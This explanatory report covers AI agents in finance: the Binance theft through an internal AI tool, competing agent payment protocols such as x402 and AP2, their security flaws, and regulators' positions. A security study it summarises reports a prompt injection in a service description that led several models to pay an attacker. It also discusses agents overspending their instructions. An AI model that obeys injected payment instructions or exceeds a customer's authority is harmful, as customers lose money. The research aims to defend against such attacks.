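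Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. Those steps included reused passwords or keys and an overly broad permission to put software into live systems. The hijacked tool belonged to Binance's staff and was not a customer's trading agent, so the theft is poor evidence about the safety of MCP connections to brokers. It is better evidence of the risk of giving an agent broad permissions, since anyone who takes control of the agent can use them.

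After the theft, Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. A month later, a co-chief executive said that Binance would tighten staff access, some of which it had loosened during that year's push to use AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* also reports that Binance had invited three outside companies to audit its security.

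The response elsewhere was more general. Other exchanges strengthened their security and called for more sharing of threat information (Kitson, 2026, *Crypto exchanges call for swift security measures after Binance hack*). American regulators checked on banks' systems, according to iTnews' *Binance hack prompted US regulators to check in on bank systems*. No shared standard for agents' access appears to have changed by early December. Stock exchanges agreed on a shared safeguard soon after the flash crash, but they had a regulator that could approve one rule for all of them. Binance could correct its own permissions without waiting for a standard.

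### Choices still open

Most of these choices are still easy to change, though not all by the same people:

| Choice | Who can change it now | What would show that it had closed |
|---|---|---|
| How agents reach brokers | MCP's maintainers, if the big AI apps and brokers follow | Maintainers keep postponing removals because large brokers still use the old version |
| What an order tool looks like | Each broker or platform supplier | New brokers copy one supplier's design because agents work badly with anything else |
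| How an agent proves its identity | Each broker, or MCP's maintainers | Brokers build systems around rival schemes and refuse to accept each other's |
| How an order records intent | FIX's working group and the brokers | Private fields are in wide use before FIX publishes a common one |
| Which model a firm uses | Each firm | Firms keep a model they would rather replace because retesting costs too much |

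The design of the order tool may become standard first, because MetaQuotes and Spotware can spread one design to many brokers without a committee's agreement. That would do little harm if models continue to handle different designs. Recording identity and intent matters more, because a broker that doesn't record them now cannot reconstruct them after a dispute. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) calls traditional risk frameworks "structurally unequipped" for the speed of autonomous agents. This is a fair criticism of records, because today's order messages have no agreed place for what the customer asked for, but it goes too far for price and size limits, which work whoever sends the order.

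## Competing payment protocols for AI agents

When a person buys something online, clicking "buy" is evidence that they wanted it. When an agent pays on its own, there is no such click, so whoever approves or receives the payment needs proof of who is acting, on whose authority, for what purchase and up to what limit.

Since May 2025, companies have released at least seven protocols that handle some part of payments by AI agents. Two of them, x402 and AP2, take very different approaches.

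### A page of data for one cent

Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, released x402 in May 2025. The name refers to code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s for a form of online payment that never took off.

Suppose an agent needs a page of market data that costs one cent. It has a wallet, a program that holds its money and signs its payments. The money is USDC, a digital token that the company Circle issues and keeps worth one dollar. The x402 specification sets out these steps:

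1. **Request.** The agent's software asks the seller's server for the page.
2. **Payment required.** The server replies with a price of 10,000 units of USDC (a unit is a millionth of a dollar), the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. **Signed payment.** The wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address. It includes a number that works only once, so nobody can collect the money twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
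4. **Verification.** The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature, the balance, the amount and the deadline. The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare, an early backer of x402, explains in its documentation.
5. **Settlement.** The facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, and the server sends the page.

Cards make no sense for very small payments because the fixed fee is about 30 cents. In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, Harvey puts the cost of settling on a suitable blockchain at a hundredth of a cent.

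The wallet's signature covers the two addresses, the amount, the time window and the one-time number. It does not cover the page the agent requested, so it cannot prove what the payment bought. It also does not identify the agent or its owner. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the wallet.

That last gap matters because small payments add up. If a wallet caps each payment at 10 cents but sets no total, an agent stuck in a loop, paying one cent ten times a second, will spend $8,640 in a day. Some suppliers now sell wallets with better limits. Amazon Web Services has added caps on budget and time to its agent payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

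### A pair of boots under $150

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Suppose a customer types, "Buy me black walking boots in size 8 this week, for under $150," and goes to work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a chain of signed documents called mandates:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay.
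2. The customer reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire soon.
3. The agent finds boots for $130, and the shop sends a signed description of the purchase.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. They contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's description, which would no longer match if anyone altered it.
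5. The credential provider, such as the customer's bank, checks the payment mandate against the customer's limits and releases payment details for this purchase.
6. The shop makes the same check on the checkout mandate and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the customer is there to approve the final purchase, they sign the closed mandates themselves and nobody needs the open ones.

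AP2 therefore covers all four points, and a bank could use the documents as evidence in a dispute. But they record what the customer signed, which may differ from what the customer typed. If the customer asks for black boots, but the agent leaves out "black" and the customer doesn't notice before signing, a purchase of brown boots will pass every check.

The specification also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the seller or bank has rejected the first purchase. This rule applies to the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker. If the agent broke the rule and nobody else kept a record of used mandates, the customer could end up with two pairs of boots for $260.

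### Where the protocols compete and where they combine

The other protocols mostly cover different stages of a purchase:

| Protocol | What it does | Who wrote it | Who controls changes | Backers and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Pays for a web request | Coinbase | x402 Foundation | 40 members |
| MPP (Machine Payments Protocol) | Pays for a web request, by card or crypto | Stripe and Tempo, with help from Visa | Apparently still its authors | Over 100 services at launch |
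| AP2 | Proves that a customer authorised a purchase | Google | FIDO Alliance | Many announced partners |
| Verifiable Intent | Proves what a customer intended | Mastercard | Contributed to the FIDO Alliance | Mastercard |
| ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) | Lets a customer buy from a shop inside a chatbot | OpenAI and Stripe | Apparently still its authors | No reliable count |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Give agents card credentials and help shops recognise genuine agents | Visa | Visa | Visa's existing network |
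| Mastercard Agent Pay | Lets agents pay through Mastercard | Mastercard | Mastercard | Mastercard's existing network |

Stripe processes payments for online businesses, and Tempo is a payments blockchain linked to Stripe. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that writes open standards for logging in and proving identity.

The clearest rivals are x402 and MPP. Both let a server request payment before it answers a request, but MPP also has "sessions". Dune, a data company that sells through MPP, explains that these let an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each. A $2 limit, for example, would cover 40 queries at five cents each. ACP competes with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles catalogues and checkout and works closely with AP2.

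Other pairs of protocols can be used together. Google has built x402 into AP2, according to the Stellar foundation, which runs a blockchain that supports x402. An agent could therefore prove its authority with an AP2 mandate and move the money through x402. MPP can take card payments because Visa wrote a specification for them.

Until 2026, Coinbase could change x402 without anyone else's agreement, and Google could do the same with AP2. Both companies voluntarily gave up this control while their protocols had few users, much as Salomon did with FIX. Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April, when the alliance also set up working groups on agents' identity and payments (PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026)). Coinbase gave x402 to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) declared operational on 14 July.

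The x402 Foundation's members include Google, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, which all have schemes of their own. Rubail Birwadker, a senior Visa executive, said in the announcement that "commerce will not run on a single agent, protocol, or payment method". Joining takes little commitment and lets a company influence a standard that might win, so a long list of members shows that companies don't want to miss out, but it is weak evidence of which protocol they will use.

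Formal control of a protocol can also differ from practical control. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) cites, without having verified it, a figure of 47.1 percent for the share of reported x402 volume that goes through Coinbase's facilitator. If Coinbase declined to support a new version, the foundation could publish it but would struggle to get it widely adopted.

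### Payments that may not be commerce

The most quoted figure for agent payments is $73 million across 176 million transactions. It comes from Harvey's report, which Keyrock produced with three crypto companies, Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment was 41 cents, but the median was between one and ten cents, so a few larger payments must account for most of the money.

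Two other counts of x402 give lower totals. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses figures from the data firm Artemis and leaves out payments that Artemis identified as tests or as people paying themselves. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analysts TRM Labs, covers known facilitators on three blockchains.

| Source | Period | Value | Payments | Average |
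|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | $73 million | 176 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | $15.0 million | 109.6 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | 198.9 million | 26 cents |

Harvey's total is almost five times Visa's for nearly the same period. (Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which its own totals contradict.)

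Even the lower counts don't show how much agents spend, because a script that pays the same bill every hour leaves the same trace on a blockchain as an agent that chooses what to buy. Hodge first removed payments to oneself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then tested which payers behaved like agents, such as by varying the amounts they paid. Payers that did accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge acknowledges that this estimate may be too low, since an agent that uses a single service at a fixed price would look like a script.

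Other evidence suggests that real use is growing. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90 percent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. These figures suggest that developers now rely on the payments rather than just trying them out, although a script that tops up its wallet automatically would produce the same pattern.

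Identifiable sellers receive very little money. In the 30 days to 12 October 2026, x402intel traced only $32,900 on Base to sellers in its catalogue, an average of about $22 for each of 1,521 sellers. The total is a minimum because the catalogue misses many sellers.

MPP settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. As of 28 July, Lumar (2026), a company that assesses websites' readiness for agents, had found no verified use of AP2 in live business by an outside company. There seem to be no comparable figures for ACP or the card networks' schemes, whose payments do not appear on a public blockchain.

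### Flaws in the code and flaws in the design

Few people use these protocols yet, so this is a good time to find their faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, reports 33 vulnerabilities in three systems: 11 in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; 8 in uAgents, a toolkit from the company Fetch.ai; and 14 in AP2. One of the 33 combines three others, so there are 32 separate flaws.

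Louck looked for flaws that an attacker could exploit whichever AI model the agent used. Louck tested most of the CoralOS flaws by attacking a running copy of the system. For AP2, Louck read Google's sample code and confirmed one of the 14 flaws against a running server. Reading the sample code can establish that it contains a flaw, but companies that write their own software might not repeat it.

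Louck sorted the AP2 flaws by where they came from:

| Where the flaw is | Number | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Python sample only | 3 | Whoever copied that code |
| Both samples (Python and Go) or code they share | 8 | Whoever copied either |
| The AP2 specification | 3 | The FIDO Alliance, then every company that uses AP2 |

Most of the flaws are therefore in code, and a company can repair its own code without asking anyone. CoralOS had a flaw in its budget check for x402 payments that could let two requests arriving together both pass before either used up the money, and the next version fixed it. Such races are a practical danger. In one of Louck's tests, two copies of a program spent the same money twice in 30 percent of trials when the gap between checking and recording was a tenth of a millisecond, and in 57 percent when it was two milliseconds.

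The three flaws in the specification are more serious for lock-in. AP2 does not tie a customer's email address to a proven identity, ensure that one-time numbers are fresh, or enforce limits on who may receive the money. Another of Louck's experiments shows why the third flaw matters. A service's description contained an instruction to send payments to an attacker, and three models followed it in 99 or 100 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, and newer models have appeared since, but an enforced list of permitted payees would protect a customer even if the model followed the instruction.

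Each AP2 mandate has a version number, and the software that checks it must match that number exactly. A repair that changed the mandate's structure would need a new version, and old software would reject it. Banks, shops and agents would then have to support both versions for a while, as brokers still do with FIX. If the repair were made today, hardly any of them would have to. Louck reported the flaws on 6 July. Google's reward programme for security researchers declined the AP2 reports because the project is in a low priority tier, which does not settle whether Google accepts the findings. It is unclear whether the FIDO Alliance has since closed the three gaps.

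*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) tested the x402 protocol itself, which Louck did not do, and concluded that it is "not yet fully secure by construction".

### What a switch would cost

Nobody seems to have published estimates of the cost of moving from one agent payment protocol to another. The figures below are rough guesses, at $800 for a day of staff time, and are meant only to compare the parties:

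| Who | What the work includes | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant whose payment processor supports both protocols | Turning on the new one and testing refunds | 3 | $2,400 |
| Merchant with its own connection | Rebuilding checkout, order records and refunds | 30 | $24,000 |
| Agent developer | Changing the wallet, spending limits and payment code, then retesting the agent | 20 | $16,000 |
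| Bank | New security keys, fraud checks, dispute procedures and legal review | 1,500 | $1.2 million |

Most merchants would probably be in the first group. Stripe, Adyen and Fiserv, which process payments for many shops, all belong to the x402 Foundation, and AP2 lets a shop delegate its checks to its processor. A small seller of data might not bother with even the cheap option. A seller earning x402intel's minimum of $22 a month would need three years of revenue to pay for one day's work.

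A developer's largest cost in switching protocols may come from asking customers to repeat their setup. Suppose 10,000 customers have each approved an agent's spending, and the new protocol requires them to approve it again. If a fifth never do and each was worth $50 a year, the developer loses $100,000 a year, about six times what it spent on programming. Customers may also have to fund a new wallet. As with typists who had learned QWERTY, users could be hard to move even if the technology is easy to change.

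The bank has the most to rebuild in a move, but it would not have to honour old open mandates for years, because under AP2 they should expire as soon as the task allows. It would still need to keep the records for as long as a customer could dispute a payment.

### Will one protocol take over?

Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that network effects "tend to act like magnets for more activity". On this view, x402's lead will attract more activity and so widen. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing to be the default for payments between machines.

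x402's lead is less secure than its transaction count makes it look. People who send payments to their own wallets or run tests can stop using it at any time. Only buyers and sellers who would lose trade by leaving bring the protocol closer to a tipping point, and there is little evidence that x402 has many of them.

USDC looks closer to being locked in than the x402 protocol does. Harvey found that 98.6 percent of payments used USDC, and Hodge found that it made up 99.6 percent of the value. According to Dune, x402 now works with a much wider range of tokens, so the technical barrier to using another one is low. But a seller would gain little from accepting a second token until buyers held it, and buyers have little reason to hold it until sellers accept it. Because almost all x402 payments use USDC, trouble at Circle, its issuer, would affect nearly all of them at once.

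Harvey argues that the protocols are "stacking" more than competing, and that what matters is which companies control the most layers. By Harvey's count, Coinbase and Stripe each cover five of the six layers, including wallets, payment protocols and settlement. If Harvey is right, open protocols may not make it easy to leave a supplier. A developer who uses Coinbase's wallet, blockchain and facilitator could replace x402 with MPP and still depend on Coinbase for the rest. Coinbase and Tempo helped with the report, though its conclusion is not very flattering to them.

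The opposite view is that intermediaries will translate between protocols, so merchants won't have to care which one an agent uses. Visa's report predicts that the card and crypto camps will converge, and MPP already settles both card and crypto payments. Version 2 of x402 lets developers add a blockchain or payment type without changing the standard, according to x402's launch announcement. The same version renamed the fields that carry the payment, so software written for the old names could not read them. x402's backers made this change in December 2025, though, seven months after launch, when few sellers had to adapt.

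Translation between payment protocols works well when both sides need the same information. A processor can take a card payment and pay a seller in USDC because each side only needs to know who pays whom and how much. Translation is much less useful for proving what the customer authorized. If a bank requires an AP2 mandate, a processor that receives a plain x402 payment cannot supply the customer's signed limit, because the customer never signed one. In the other direction, the x402 signature has no field for the mandate, so somebody has to store it separately. Swift's translations between old and new payment messages lost data for a similar reason.

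Louck's own remedy, a program that sits between agents and services and blocks bad requests, has the same limit. It required no changes to the systems behind it and stopped most of the attacks routed through it, but it could not protect against 14 of the flaws, including two of the three in AP2's specification.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without a common standard the industry could end up with incompatible payment models, each with its own integration burden. His view is to be expected, since FIDO develops standards, but the costs for banks support it. At $1.2 million each, supporting four schemes would cost a bank $4.8 million before maintenance, although some of the legal and fraud work would carry over. A bank would probably choose one or two.

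The methods agents use to move money will therefore probably stay easy to change, but the way they prove their authority could become hard to change once banks and card networks build their dispute procedures around one kind of mandate. A card network could still set a date for its banks to switch, as Swift did, but Swift's move took seven years. The FIDO Alliance can still fix AP2's three gaps before most banks have built anything.

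## Regulators' first positions on AI agents

How a bank should treat a disputed payment by an AI agent depends partly on whom the law holds responsible, which regulators and courts decide. By December 2026, most of the main financial regulators had taken some position on AI agents. They agree on many points, mainly because they are applying rules that predate agents, and they have made few new commitments.

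| Regulator | What it issued | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers | A passage on agents in its annual oversight report | December 2025 | Guidance |
| ESMA, for the EU | A briefing on algorithmic trading that covers AI | 2026 | Guidance on existing law |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Guidelines on AI risk | 7 October 2026 | Guidance, from October 2027 |
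| CFTC, for American futures | A public forum on agents | 28 October 2026 | None |
| Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong | A survey of firms and a promise of guidance | 2 November 2026 | Speech |
| MAS | A promise of a "know your agent" protocol | 19 November 2026 | Speech |
| FCA, for Britain | Expectations for firms and technology companies | 24 November 2026 | Guidance on existing law and rules |

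The SEC's most relevant position, its 2010 market access rule, predates all of these. The rule requires brokers to check every order, whether a person or a program sends it.

A speech is not binding, and the speaker can change position soon afterwards. Guidance is only loosely binding. For example, breaching MAS's guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can count a breach against a firm when it assesses the firm's risks. Changing a rule usually requires a proposal and a consultation, and changing a law requires parliament to act. In Dubai, the DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) has less force than any of these, because it carries a notice that its suggestions do not "create, change, or signal supervisory requirements".

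On six choices, the positions compare as follows:

| Choice | United States | Britain | EU | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an agent | FINRA's description (guidance) | Depends on the activity (law) | Part of algorithmic trading (law) | Part of AI in general (guidance) | A survey definition (no force) |
| Responsibility | The broker, for shares (rule) | The firm and its senior managers (law and rules) | The firm (law) | The firm, even for a supplier's AI (guidance) | People at the firm (speech) |
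| Registration | Depends on the activity (law) | Depends on the activity (law) | Depends on the activity (law) | Existing licences (law) | Existing licences (law) |
| Identity | An open question (speech) | Each firm works it out (guidance) | Codes for firms' own algorithms (rule) | A common protocol (speech) | A project at the banking regulator |
| Human approval | Firms consider where they need it (guidance) | Controls that work in real time (guidance) | Monitoring and a kill switch (rule) | More control for more discretion (speech) | Not at every step (speech) |
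| Records | Brokers' general duties (rule) | One person or algorithm per decision (rule) | One person or algorithm per decision (rule) | Check and record before acting (white paper) | Nothing specific yet |

### What counts as an agent

Hong Kong has the most specific definition. For its survey, the SFC described agentic AI as AI that can decide on and carry out steps towards a goal, including by using data and tools and, once authorised, acting with limited human instruction, according to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). By that definition, a program that buys 1,000 shares every four minutes on a fixed timetable is not an agent, because it does not choose its steps. EU law treats trading by either that program or a fully autonomous agent as algorithmic trading. British law regulates mainly by activity, so a chatbot that recommends a particular fund may be giving financial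 advice, which requires authorisation, even if it never places an order.

So far the SFC has used its definition only to classify survey answers. In its survey of 20 large financial groups, 30 percent of respondents (probably six groups) were using agentic AI and another 25 percent (probably five) were trying it out. The definition would have more influence if the SFC copied it into its guidance and other regulators borrowed it, as the EU kept much of a 2011 draft when it defined algorithmic trading.

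Trade bodies want regulators to agree on a definition of AI but favour different ones. In *FIX recommends regulatory approaches to AI in trading* (2026), FIX Trading Community, the organisation behind the FIX protocol, asked for a global definition of AI in trading, warning that firms could otherwise exploit the differences between markets. ASIFMA (2026), which represents banks and fund managers in Asia, preferred the general definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Neither would help much with agents, because a definition that covers all AI does not distinguish the systems that can act by themselves.

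### Who pays for a mistake

The regulators come closest to agreement on responsibility. The FCA considers a firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built or bought an AI system (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). It had already said in December 2025 that it would apply its existing regimes for senior managers and consumer protection to agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Singapore's guidelines hold firms accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). Kelvin Wong, the SFC's chairman, said that firms can delegate functions but cannot outsource responsibility.

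These positions concern what a firm owes its regulator and do not settle who bears a customer's loss. Suppose a customer tells a technology company's agent to spend up to $500 on flights, and it spends $5,000 through the customer's bank. A regulator can ask whether the bank had adequate controls, but someone must still bear the extra $4,500, whether the customer, the bank, the airline or the technology company.

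Regulators have mostly raised liability for AI agents' actions as a question. CFTC chairman Michael Selig asked at the agency's forum who is liable when an agent causes harm. MAS head Chia Der Jiun asked in November who is responsible if an agent goes beyond its instructions. The FCA told firms to consider what liabilities they would take on by accepting payments that an agent instructs.

Older consumer law may determine who bears the loss, although it was not written for agents. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers, a customer who lends someone a bank card generally bears the loss if that person overspends, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary cites relatives and co-workers as people this could cover. It is unclear whether software can count as such a person. If courts decided it could, the customer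 in the example would lose the $4,500.

### Who has to register

Selig also asked whether an agent's developer must register. The existing rules are fairly clear for a developer who trades only their own money or who manages other people's. They are less clear for a company that sells an agent, leaves the money in the customer's account and never discusses particular trades with the customer.

The FCA has gone further than the CFTC. It told technology companies that whether they need authorisation depends on what their agents do, not on whether they call themselves technology providers. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require it. But Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so the FCA can explain and enforce the rules but not change their scope. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), a review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills had already identified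 the important change as the move from helping customers to acting for them. *FCA’s Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm Freeths, describes the FCA as considering whether some AI services are coming to resemble regulated advice.

FINRA offers a precedent for registering developers. Since 2017, it has required people at a broker who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to register and pass an exam. The rule covers only people who work for or with a broker, so it might apply to a broker's programmer who writes an agent's instructions but would not apply to the engineers at an AI company who trained the model.

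The CFTC's position could change quickly. Its forum discussed topics but proposed nothing, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) noted beforehand. Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). Risk.net has since published an article headlined *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. In April 2026 Selig was the CFTC's only commissioner, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). While that lasts, he can adopt a rule alone, but a later majority with different views would have little reason to feel bound by it.

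### Identity, approval and records

"Know your agent" is a deliberate echo of "know your customer", the checks a bank makes before opening an account. Selig asked at the forum whether such checks are needed. Singapore has decided that they are, and Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, describes what MAS wants its protocol to tell a bank:

- who the agent is and whom it represents
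- what authority and instructions it has
- where it comes from and how reliable it is

The bank would then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate, secure channel. Much of this overlaps with AP2, whose signed mandates already record what a customer has authorized and the limits. Reliability is the new part and probably the hardest, since any test result, like a FIX certificate, goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

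In Britain, the FCA expects each firm to work out for itself how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and how to help when something goes wrong. It plans a "policy sprint" with firms and technology companies, which could lead to a shared approach. Hong Kong's banking regulator launched Project SAGE in November to explore safeguards for autonomous transactions (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*).

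Hong Kong has been the most specific about human approval. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said that manually reviewing every intermediate step was impractical, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026). She is surely right. If an agent takes 40 steps per order and a firm sends 500 orders a day, reviewing each step for 30 seconds would occupy about 21 people full time. Leung suggested giving agents more freedom first in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office tasks, with stricter safeguards for investment advice, portfolio decisions and trades.

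In July, Singapore's MAS and a group of firms published a technical alternative to checking by hand, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework. Before an agent's proposed action goes ahead, a checkpoint compares it with the agent's instructions and risk limits and records it (Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026)). If the checkpoint also keeps records of the actions it blocks, investigators could see what an agent tried to do as well as what it did. Firms have tried SAFR on routine payments, document reviews and drafting material for clients, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*. These tasks are narrow, so the trials provide little evidence about an agent that picks its own trades.

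### Answers by default

In nearly every position above, regulators treat an agent as somebody's tool, usually that of the regulated firm that uses it. This approach follows from laws that give duties to people and companies, not from a comparison of alternatives. It also lets victims and regulators know whom to contact, and gives the firm a reason to test the agents it uses.

The assumption fits badly when the agent belongs to the customer. The bank did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it, and the customer cannot inspect it much better. The AI company knows the most about how the agent behaves but may have no contract with the bank and no financial regulator. Robinhood's terms make customers solely responsible for their agents. If other brokers copy these terms, courts and insurers may come to treat that arrangement as normal before any regulator has considered it.

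The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association asked the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) to let outside suppliers keep responsibility for the parts of a system that they control. MAS still held firms accountable, so its treatment of firms' own suppliers was a deliberate choice. How to treat customers' agents remains unsettled in Singapore too.

Sharing a password is another default. Chia warned consumers not to give agents their login details, because safeguards are still too weak. But many financial institutions have not yet offered agents another way to access accounts, so a customer who wants an agent to pay bills may ignore the warning. A bank that sees only a correct password cannot tell the agent from the customer. If institutions later offer another method, each customer who set up an agent with a password would have to be persuaded to set it up again.

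None of these positions clearly requires anyone to keep what a customer originally typed to an agent that an outside company runs. Trade reports in Britain and the EU don't have to include it either. Companies will therefore keep or delete it according to their own privacy policies and storage costs.

### Acting early or waiting

People who want regulators to act early have their strongest case on identity and records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that shared systems outside the agent are needed to assure the other party that a human will answer for what the agent does, because making a model behave well does not provide that assurance. The paper proposes ways to tie an agent's actions to an accountable person, perhaps by extending existing login systems, along with certificates of an agent's properties, incident reports and means of undoing its actions.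 It is a design proposal, so it does not show whether such systems would work in finance or what they would cost.

Adding records to a system already in use can take regulators years, as it did in American stock markets. After the flash crash, the SEC decided it needed a single record connecting orders to the brokers and customers behind them. It adopted the requirement in July 2012, and brokers began reporting share orders in June 2020. Disputes over cost and privacy, along with a change of contractor, caused part of the delay, but a market that had started with such a record would have avoided most of the work.

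The opposing argument is that rules for today's agents will soon be out of date. ASIFMA told MAS that prescriptive rules "may quickly become obsolete", and it had good examples. The draft guidelines referred to particular types of processor and seemed to rest on the assumptions of older machine learning. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, warned against premature regulation or guidance. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, partly sympathises with this view. In June he said that technology was moving faster than traditional regulation, and that the FCA would not rely on detailed rules alone (Charltons Quantum, *United Kingdom FCA Outlines AI First Regulatory Strategy for Financial Services*, 2026).

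The other complaint is about scope. ASIFMA called Singapore's draft "overly broad" because it might require full controls for minor internal tools. Firms were also unsure whether ten agents running on one system would need ten entries in the list of AI uses that each firm must keep. Early rules can fail because they are too broad. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. Critics said its definition of the technology could cover a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

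FIX Trading Community's ten recommendations to MAS don't belong neatly to either camp. The organisation called the draft an excellent start that needed more depth. Some of its requests would make the guidelines more detailed, and several contradict ASIFMA's:

| Subject | FIX Trading Community | ASIFMA |
|---|---|---|
| Judging risk | Keep impact, complexity and reliance, and add contagion and sensitivity to small changes | Drop complexity as a main factor |
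| Committees | Set up committees that cross departments | Let firms use the committees they have |
| List of AI systems | More detailed than today's lists of algorithms | Full detail only for higher-risk uses |
| Changes to a system | Assess retraining, new data and edited prompts separately | Notices of changes only from directly contracted suppliers of general AI |

The difference probably reflects the concerns of each group's members. FIX's recommendations cover trading, where one firm's faulty program can hurt others, while ASIFMA's cover everything a bank does, including its IT helpdesk. FIX also recommended building on RTS 6, the European code for algorithmic trading. That would spare international firms a second set of tests, but each regulator that borrows from the code gives the EU another reason not to change it.

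A little arithmetic shows why both camps can be right about different duties. Let $C$ be what a bank spends if it includes a requirement while building its system for agents, and $L$ what it spends to add the requirement later. Let $p$ be the chance that an early requirement proves wrong, so that the bank has to replace it at cost $L$. Acting early costs $C + pL$ on average and waiting costs $L$, assuming that regulators get it right the second time. Acting early is cheaper when

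$$p < 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an identity check costs $100,000 to include now ($C$) and $600,000 to add later ($L$). Including it now is cheaper unless the chance of error exceeds 83 percent. A duty to run a particular test every year costs about as much to start in 2029 as it does today, so $C$ and $L$ are nearly equal and even a small chance of error favours waiting. The formula leaves out accidents during the wait, which favour acting early, and the danger of locking in a bad design that later regulators may never replace, which favours waiting.

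Even UK Finance asked regulators to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty", and how a bank recognises an agent is one of them. Singapore wants a shared identity protocol but has issued only general guidelines on managing risk. Both Singapore and Hong Kong plan to say more about agents later.

MAS's final guidelines also met some of the industry's requests. MAS had proposed a twelve-month transition, and ASIFMA asked for a longer or phased one. Firms should now meet the first part of the guidelines by October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). But the guidelines still apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and each firm judges what its own use requires.

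### Pilots, expiry dates and reviews

A regulator that is unsure can try a rule on part of the market, give it an expiry date, or promise to review it. A regulator can also run a sandbox, in which selected firms test products under supervision. These devices are meant to keep a choice reversible, and American and European markets have tried all of them:

| Device | What it covered | What happened |
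|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Limits on selling borrowed shares as prices fall, lifted for about 1,000 companies from 2005 | The SEC abolished the limits for all shares in 2007, then adopted a new version in 2010 |
| Pilot | Wider price steps for about 1,200 smaller companies, 2016 to 2018 | The wider steps lapsed on schedule |
| Pilot | Lower exchange fees, which the SEC planned in 2018 | Exchanges sued, and a court struck down the pilot in 2020 before it began |
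| Expiry date | Price bands and market-wide triggers in American share trading | The exchanges renewed both until they became permanent |
| Scheduled review | American circuit-breaker triggers, from 1988 | No change for more than eight years |
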